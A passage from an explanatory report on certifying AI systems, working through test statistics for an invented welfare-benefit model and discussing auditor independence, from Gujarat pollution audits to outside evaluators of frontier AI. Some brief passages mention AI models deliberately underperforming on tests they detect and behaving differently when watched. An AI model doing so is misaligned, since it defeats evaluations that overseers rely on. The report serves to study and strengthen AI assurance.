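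- Regular cases, such as a complete application with minor differences in spelling.
- Robustness cases, such as an application with several blank fields.
- Cases outside the system's intended domain, such as a claim for a benefit that didn't exist when the company trained the model. Here the right response might be to give no score and pass the file to a person.

*certAInty*, by Denzel, Forster and colleagues, describes how a certifier starts each assessment by copying the general scheme into a project for the customer, then picks the relevant objectives, assesses compliance with them and issues the certificate. The team also built software that reruns the technical tests whenever the model's code or data changes.

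The version of CertAInty that Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues describe has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Reliability has 105 means for 36 objectives, while human oversight has only 65 for 62. The researchers found 95 technical methods for properties such as reliability, transparency and security, and selected 50 of the reliability methods for practical tests. They say that human oversight is much harder to automate and lacks established methods, so an assessor would have less technical help in checking the investigators' oversight than in testing the model.

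The researchers tried the scheme on software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on construction sites. Denzel and colleagues add autonomous driving as a third case. None of these systems works with application forms, so the welfare office would need to check that the test methods suit its data.

CertAInty also leaves the customer to state the performance it expects, much as the Fraunhofer catalogue left its users to set the 60% minimum. The version that Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues describe did not yet cover fairness, partly because there is no universally accepted way to measure it. Denzel and colleagues now list fairness among the properties that the scheme's methods can assess.

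## How strong a claim the test results can support

In the invented audit, the benefit model flagged 142 of 4,750 honest applicants, or 2.99%, against a limit of 3%. Another random sample from the same office would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error of a percentage p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.25 percentage points here. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident only that the model's long-run rate is below 3.4%. Among 190,000 honest applicants a year, a rate of 3.4% would mean 6,460 wrong flags, compared with the 5,700 allowed under the limit.

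The certificate could truthfully state that the model flagged no more than 3% of honest applicants in the test, but not that the same will hold next year. NIST, the US standards institute, separates these two claims in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). The news site ExecutiveGov summarises "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as an estimate for the wider population of similar questions.

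The scheme owner has to decide whether the pass rule applies to the error rate in the sample or to the model's true error rate. If it applies to the sample, a model with a true rate of exactly 3% passes about half the time. If it requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3%, the laboratory can accept no more than about 122 wrong flags, or 2.6%. A model with a true rate of 2.5% would then fail more than a third of the time, though it meets the limit. Only a larger sample reduces both the risk of passing a model that should fail and the risk of failing one that should pass.

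### Tests that find no failures

Some errors should almost never happen, such as the product attaching one applicant's score to another's file. Suppose the laboratory submits 300 applications, checks which file each score goes to, and finds no mix-ups.

If the true rate of mix-ups is p, each application has a chance of 1 − p of going through correctly. The chance that n independent applications all do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The laboratory then looks for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

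(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. With 300 tests and no failures, the bound is 1%. The table uses the exact formula.

| Clean tests needed | Claim at 95% confidence | Mix-ups a year among 200,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Below 5% | Fewer than 10,000 |
| 299 | Below 1% | Fewer than 2,000 |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% | Fewer than 200 |
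| 29,956 | Below 0.01% | Fewer than 20 |
| 299,572 | Below 0.001% | Fewer than 2 |

So a result of 300 tests with no failures is compatible with almost 2,000 mix-ups a year. Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. When a side effect never appeared in a trial, they expect the company to put the upper limit of its risk at 3/n, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

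The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, a laboratory would get 299 clean results at most 5% of the time. The confidence level does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the assessor knew before testing.

The laboratory must fix the number of tests in advance, because anyone who keeps testing will eventually get 299 results in a row without a mix-up. If the laboratory finds one mix-up, it needs 473 tests in total to support "below 1%", and it must have planned for that in advance too.

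### Differences between groups

Fairness tests need larger samples than many people expect. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of honest people in one group and 13% in another. The laboratory accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one. That 80% is the test's power. The two choices contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 to the usual formula for the number of people in each group:

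n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87] / (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770

For a gap half as wide, 10% against 11.5%, the laboratory would need about 6,700 honest people in each group.

In the invented audit, the sample included 475 honest applicants from one district and 4,275 from the others combined. The laboratory could hardly have missed the gap between 12% and 2%, but it would have detected a gap between 13% and 10% slightly less than half the time. If an audit report says there was "no significant difference between districts", the reader should look for the smallest difference that the test could reliably have found.

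Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If the model treats 20 districts equally and the laboratory tests each one with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the laboratory has roughly a 64% chance of wrongly finding unfairness in at least one district. It can use a stricter threshold for each district, but then it needs even more people in the sample.

### Test cases that resemble one another

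The formulas so far assume that each test case adds new information. Suppose the software company adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. The laboratory writes 100 questions, words each one ten ways, and reports 1,000 tests. A chatbot that gets one wording of a question right will probably get the others right too.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the answers within a group are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For groups of m cases, they divide the number of tests by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. If the chatbot made no mistakes, the laboratory could claim a failure rate below roughly 1.1%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent tests.

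Real correlations can be much higher. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small language model on school maths problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The correlation was about 0.74, and the ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same software project, the correlation was only about 0.04, so a laboratory can't use one figure for every kind of test.

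Qiu also showed that a small pilot, or earlier results from other systems, can predict this loss of precision well. A laboratory that finds no failures will need such data because it cannot estimate the correlation from results that are all the same. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a record with no failures can justify less confidence than a record with a few. One possible reason is that having no failures makes it more plausible that the tests were near-copies of one another.

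### Errors by an automated judge

Reading thousands of chatbot answers is slow, so laboratories often have another language model grade them. Suppose this automated judge catches 80% of bad answers and clears 95% of good ones, and marks 6% of the chatbot's answers as bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Applied to failures, it is:

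true rate = (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3%

Of 10,000 answers, 133 are bad, and the judge flags 107 of them. It also wrongly flags 493 of the 9,867 good answers, so more than four-fifths of the 600 answers it flags are good.

The corrected failure rate is sensitive to small changes in the judge's accuracy. If the judge clears 94% of good answers, the measured 6% implies no failures, and if it clears 96%, the true rate is 2.6%. The laboratory has to estimate the judge's accuracy on good and bad answers from a sample that people have graded. With 200 good and 200 bad answers in that sample, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate from zero to about 5%, even after the judge has graded 10,000 answers.

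If people instead read 400 randomly chosen answers and found five bad ones, the interval would run from about 0.4% to 2.9%. For a failure this rare, the laboratory would learn more by paying people to read the answers than to check the automated judge. Lee and colleagues also conclude that using such a judge beats purely human grading only for some combinations of failure rate and judge accuracy.

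A judge's error rates can also change with the system it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality by the denominator of the formula above, which is 0.75 in the chatbot example. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading one model and only 0.09 when grading another. Correcting both models' results with error rates measured on only one of them can make the better model appear, with high confidence, to be worse. A laboratory should therefore recheck its judge for each product it certifies.

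Adding more automated judges helps less than expected. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families tended to make the same mistakes, so the panel was only about as informative as two independent ones. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same judge on one benchmark carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

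### How much a buyer learns from a pass

A buyer wants to know how likely a certified product is to be sound, meaning it would meet the requirement in real use. Bayes' rule gives this probability, but the buyer needs to know how many of the submitted products are unsound and how often unsound ones pass.

Suppose 1,000 products go through an assessment and 700 of them are sound. Sound products pass 95% of the time, so 665 get a certificate. Unsound products pass 40% of the time, which adds another 120. The probability that a certified product is sound is then:

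665 / (665 + 120) ≈ 85%

The pass has raised the buyer's confidence that the product is sound from 70% to 85%. If only 300 of the 1,000 products had been sound, the same assessment would have raised it from 30% to about 50%. A scheme can't print one probability on every certificate, because the probability depends on what share of the applicants' products are sound.

Repeat attempts weaken the certificate further. A model with a 10% chance of passing by luck on each attempt has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least once in five. If the unsound products in the example could try five times without improving, 92% of them would pass. The certificate would then raise the buyer's confidence from 70% to only 72%. To hold the chance of a lucky pass at 10% over five attempts, the scheme owner would have to lower it to about 2% per attempt. Publishing the number of attempts is easier and at least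 lets buyers judge for themselves.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Suppose 520 prompts produce none. This result is about 14 times more likely if the model's harm rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times more likely at a rate of 0.05% than at 0.1%. A buyer who thought those two rates equally likely before the test should now be 56% confident in the lower one.

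Kaur argues that better tests can make up for small samples. If a red team's attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts would be for distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one. If the attacks succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, a failed attack would not help distinguish them. The success rate against unsafe models, which red teams like to report, is therefore not enough to interpret a failed attack without the success rate against safe ones.

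### Assumptions behind the numbers

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble real use, that the system stays the same, and that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. A bigger sample doesn't help if any of these assumptions is false.

The laboratory met the first condition for one office by drawing applications at random from last year's files. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody could convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. An office with more self-employed applicants therefore can't simply adopt the first office's error rate. The second condition fails when the company updates the model or the benefit rules change.

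On the third, Kaur cites recent evidence that AI models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. The benefit model has no apparent way to recognise a test, because a test application looks like any other. But a chatbot may detect that a question is artificial. If it then behaves differently, a thousand more such prompts can't show how it behaves in real use. The assessor would have to disguise the tests or examine records of real conversations.

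### Failure rates too low to test

Safety engineers want aircraft controls and nuclear plants to have failure rates far below any in the table. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe a computer that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. It would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

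Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered two ways around this. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. This works if the versions fail independently, but in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

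Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see it run that long. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

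Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but that engineers can test quickly. The benefit product is one of these. If each test takes a tenth of a second and software can check the result, the laboratory could run the 300,000 tests for mix-ups in about eight hours. Testing for wrong flags would take much longer, because an investigator has to find out whether each applicant was honest. At 10,000 files a year, checking 300,000 applications would take the office 30 years.

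Designers can also reduce the need for extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needs separate safety mechanisms. Likewise, the welfare office can accept a weaker claim about the model if an investigator reads each file before any payment stops.

### Adding process evidence and operating data

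An assessor usually has some evidence besides the test results, which may include the company's good record or an earlier version's years of use. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that such evidence could add to test results, but expected only a modest gain. If all ten earlier products from the same process met their targets, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next will meet its target is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That still leaves about an 8% chance that it will miss the target, and the new product may differ from the old ones.

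Later work shows how much such a belief can reduce the testing needed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked how far a driverless car must travel without a fatal accident before an assessor can claim, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. The ordinary calculation, which applies the 3/n rule to the American fatality rate, gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs only 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

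Their method requires just one prior belief, the assessor's confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal, ε. It then makes the most pessimistic assumption compatible with that belief, which is that otherwise the rate lies just above the claimed limit, p, where tests are least likely to expose it. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

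Suppose the software company designed its product to mix up no more than 0.01% of files, and the laboratory wants to claim a rate below 0.1%. If process evidence makes the assessor 90% confident that the company met its goal, 830 clean tests are enough, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary rule. At 10% confidence, the laboratory needs about 5,710. The laboratory cannot support a claim stricter than the company's goal, however many clean tests it runs.

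The weak point is the 90%. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't justify it, since it gives no figure for how often certified companies' products meet such goals. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that engineers still had little hard evidence of how well recommended practices work. They also denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can show. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but assessors had to worry more about whether the software that checks the answers was correct.

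Operating data can supply some of the missing evidence. If another office has processed 200,000 applications with the same product and recorded no mix-ups, the 3/n rule puts the rate below 0.0015%. But this holds only if somebody would have noticed a mix-up, and offices don't check every file as a laboratory does.

Data from an older version of a system is less useful for assessing a new version than it seems. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs to drive another 19 million miles without one. At 80% confidence it needs to drive 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor no longer has strong independent grounds for trusting the design.

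The records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides whether to step in when a driverless car may be in danger. Its example has 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log contains only "four failures", the assessor must guess how many were of each kind, and the paper shows that even guesses meant to be cautious can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The welfare office should therefore record whether each error flagged an honest person or missed a false claim. It will find missed false claims only if investigators also check some of the applications that the model didn't flag.

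## Choosing, paying and checking the assessors

All these calculations assume that the laboratory reports what it measured. In most certification schemes, the company under assessment chooses and pays its own assessor, and can switch to another the next year. A strict laboratory therefore risks losing customers to a lenient one.

Assessors can be lenient without inventing data, and they might not think of it as cheating. The benefit model met its overall limit of 3% with 142 wrong flags, and one more would have put it over. A laboratory that found 143 and wanted to keep the customer could pass the model by deciding that one of those applicants was too doubtful a case to count as honest. An auditor of the company's procedures could similarly record a serious lapse as a minor one.

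### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of how much this matters comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

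The rules required audit teams to include members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

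The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 240 of them nothing changed. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
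- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

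False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new terms. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more violations at the plants where the researchers assigned and paid them, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the change.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. More truthful reports would probably have changed little if the regulator had ignored them.

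The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings, and an auditor whom the plant can replace still gains from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The reform also did not end false reporting. At plants under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

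An AI scheme could copy most of this, though a back-check is harder to design. A second laboratory could run the benefit model on the first laboratory's 5,000 applications. If the model always gives the same file the same score, the flags should match exactly, so this would expose an invented result with little work. Detecting a sample that the first laboratory had chosen to make the model look good would require a fresh random sample, and investigators would have to check another 5,000 applications. Two honest laboratories with samples of this size could also differ by about 0.7 percentage points by chance. A gap between 2.9% and 3.5% would therefore not be evidence of a problem, but a gap between 2.9% and 4.5% would need an explanation.

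The scheme owner can also compare each laboratory's results across customers, which costs almost nothing. One model at 2.99% is unremarkable, but if a laboratory's last 20 customers all scored between 2.7% and 3%, the scheme owner should order some back-checks. The pattern alone doesn't prove that the laboratory misreported results, because companies may tune their products to just meet the limit. Duflo and colleagues considered the same explanation in Gujarat and needed the colleges' measurements to reject it.

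### Who applies for a seal

A certificate that is easy to get may also attract the companies that least deserve it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this on about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison covered only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

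A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Edelman's figures imply that about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Seeing the seal should therefore have made a visitor who knew this more suspicious of the site.

TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year, so it would lose a fee by refusing or revoking a seal. It relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves. It had reportedly revoked two seals in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints about certified sites and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything.

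The measure of trustworthiness is open to dispute. It came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to websites to see how much junk mail followed and tested their downloads for spyware. TRUSTe's privacy rules restricted neither junk mail nor spyware. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the research appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful site had to make changes first. But those figures are compatible with Edelman's, because turning away 12% of applicants won't keep out most bad sites if they are much keener than good ones to get a seal.

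A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy. That number is too small to be sure that the seal was informative. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applications and later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. A strict scheme may work well and still lose most of its potential members to a more lenient competitor.

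### Hiring audits in New York

A legal requirement to have an audit should stop companies from opting out. New York City has enforced such a requirement since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

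The audit is narrow. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it must at least compare how often the tool selects people, or how it scores them, by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 25% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.72. American employers usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and requires no action after a bad result. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also don't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, or whether they examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

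The city doesn't approve auditors. Its rules exclude anyone who helped to develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but they let the employer hire the auditor.

Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same tool, and the one that describes the score as one of several equally weighted factors would need no audit.

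For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that 19 audits were published in the law's first six months. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because an employer without a report may not use such a tool, may believe that the law doesn't cover it, or may be hiding a bad result. The first study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

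The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below it. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding an audit may be rational, because a bad ratio can help someone who sues for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

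In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

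The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate and better handling of complaints. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under a new commissioner. More inspectors would help with faulty reports, but they would have a harder time with employers who claim their tools fall outside the law. *Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give the score, and that employers file their reports in one public place.

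### Remedies and their drawbacks

Accreditation is the usual safeguard. For audits of AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets extra rules, for instance on what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. A minimum time makes it harder to sell an audit for less than the work costs, as happened in Gujarat. But the standard doesn't cover tests of a model, and under accreditation the client usually still chooses and pays the assessor.

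Accreditation bodies also watch some audits in person. These witnessed audits can reveal an auditor who doesn't understand the subject. They are less likely to reveal one who misreports results, since few people would do that in front of an observer. An unannounced repeat of the work is better at detecting misreporting. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system seemed to report more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their plants, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

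Professional certification applies to individual assessors, who would pass an exam, follow a code of conduct and risk losing their qualification if they broke it. This might give a junior auditor the confidence to resist a manager who wants to please a client, but it protects the public only if somebody checks the assessors' work and withdraws the qualification from those who break the code. The Gujarat auditors had degrees and could lose their certification too, yet most still gave the regulator the results the plants wanted.

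The strongest evidence is for assigning assessors and paying them from a common fund, which were tested as part of the Gujarat package. In a voluntary scheme, however, a company that dislikes its assigned laboratory can get a different certification mark elsewhere. There may also be only two or three laboratories that understand benefit systems, leaving few to choose from at random. Somebody has to set the fee, and laboratories will cut corners if it is too low. The scheme owner might also become lenient if its income depends on the number of certificates issued, as TRUSTe's did.

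The welfare office, as the customer, could avoid the first of these problems by making certification under this particular scheme a condition of the contract, with the scheme owner choosing the laboratory. Each bidder would pay the same fee into a fund, whether its model passed or failed. EU law already removes the choice of notified body for some biometric systems that police and migration authorities use.

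A laboratory also needs the right to publish what it finds, including a failure. Otherwise the company can withhold a failing result, as some New York employers apparently did. Companies may refuse to take part if they fear that a published report would help competitors or attackers, so the scheme owner could let them remove specific details. It could also keep a public register of every assessment that starts, so that outsiders would notice a missing report. Cautious companies would probably then hire another laboratory for a private trial first, which would hide their early failures but encourage them to fix the model before the official test.

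Liability gives the assessor a financial reason to be careful. Edelman suggested holding certifiers liable if they fall short of a reasonable standard of care, since at the time they earned a fee from a wrong certificate and could largely ignore its consequences. The litigation over PIP's breast implants shows how slowly liability can work. Assessors may also protect themselves with disclaimers; TRUSTe, for example, told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. Smaller laboratories might be unable to afford insurance, leaving buyers with fewer to choose from. It would help if an AI scheme specified in advance which checks the laboratory must make, so that a court can tell negligence from bad luck.

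### Britain's market-led plan

The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 relies on private firms to provide assurance and on government to help their market grow. It counted more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that their contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market.

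The government did not start by accrediting assessment bodies, and there are good reasons to wait. An accreditation body needs a settled method to judge a laboratory against, and many AI tests don't have one. In the Fraunhofer trial, for example, the assessors had to choose their own minimum accuracy. Early accreditation could also lock in weak methods, and its cost could keep out small specialist firms. But until assessors are accredited, buyers have little except a firm's reputation to go on. Reputation can mislead them, as it did with the TRUSTe seal, which was highly regarded by some of the web's biggest companies.

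In 2026 the UK government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for IT. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) gives its aims as building trust in AI and helping the economy grow through responsible adoption. BCS sets professional standards for individuals, so the choice of partner suggests an effort to qualify assessors before accrediting their employers.

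Trust and growth can conflict, because the assurance market may grow fastest if certificates are easy to get. The market's size is therefore a poor measure of whether the plan is working. A better measure would be how often a second assessor reaches the same conclusion as the first. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, and a policy paper does not bind later governments.

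### Audits of the most capable AI

Assessors of the companies that build the most capable AI depend on those companies for information as well as money. The table applies the four assurance levels from Brundage and colleagues to a hypothetical case in which a company gives auditors a safer version of its model than the one it sells.

| Level | What the auditors can use | Would they notice the switch? |
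|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to one system, and the company's statements | Probably not, unless they also test the version on sale |
| 2 | Logs, internal documents and interviews with staff | Probably, if the records are honest |
| 3 | Full access for several years | Very likely, unless the company had planned an elaborate deception |
| 4 | The same, plus unannounced inspections and tests for tampered hardware | Yes, even if the company had forged its records |

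Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the starting point for all such companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies, work under standard terms that discourage companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They leave open who should pay, but call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Under their proposal, an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several co-authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that carry out assessments of this kind, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

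In July 2026 the EU's AI Office proposed scoring outside evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The AI Office may still change its views. Strict scoring of independence would favour evaluators with many clients or outside funding, and there may be few of these in a young field.

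METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw confidential evidence when it reviewed a 2025 pilot risk report by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic gave it internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR has been careful about what to call its work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

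In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
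| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The evaluators publish independently |
| The company's control over reports | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR appears to have broader access at Anthropic than evaluators have at OpenAI, because an agreed scope lets a company exclude a subject. OpenAI has the advantage of several evaluators with different specialities, so one may notice what another misses or plays down. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Delaying a report could matter as much as redacting it. If a report on a dangerous fault comes out three months after the model goes on sale, customers will have been using the model without knowing about the fault.

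Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their independence, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners. An evaluator that loses favour at an AI company could lose its access, even if it takes no money from the company. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That much outside funding makes it easier to publish something a company dislikes, as long as the money comes from people with no stake in the result.

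## Designing a pilot and judging its results

A scheme owner can write the claim, choose the tests and find independent assessors and still not know whether the scheme works. In a pilot, organisers try the scheme on a few real organisations before anyone relies on a certificate. They learn more if the pilot can fail and they have decided in advance which results would count as failure. Organisers tend to call their pilots successful because the participants learned a lot, but that is true of nearly every pilot.

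### Usable, repeatable or effective

Kim and colleagues call an assessment method usable if its intended users can apply it easily, and effective if using it produces the desired results, such as finding faults and getting them fixed. A scheme should also be repeatable, meaning that two competent teams who assess the same object separately reach the same verdict.

A scheme can have one of these qualities without the others. Suppose a questionnaire asks only whether the software company has a written policy on bias. Any assessor could use it, and any two would agree on the answer, but it might not help the honest applicants whom the model flags.

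| Question | Smallest design that could answer it | Good result for the benefit model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the scheme usable? | One team assesses one organisation and notes everything it could not do | The laboratory finishes on budget, and the office can supply the records |
| Is it repeatable? | Two teams assess the same object without conferring | Both teams pass version 2.1, or both fail it |
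| Is it effective? | Some organisations go through the scheme and similar ones do not, with measurements of both groups before and after | Wrong flags fall further at the offices that took part |

### Choices to make before the start

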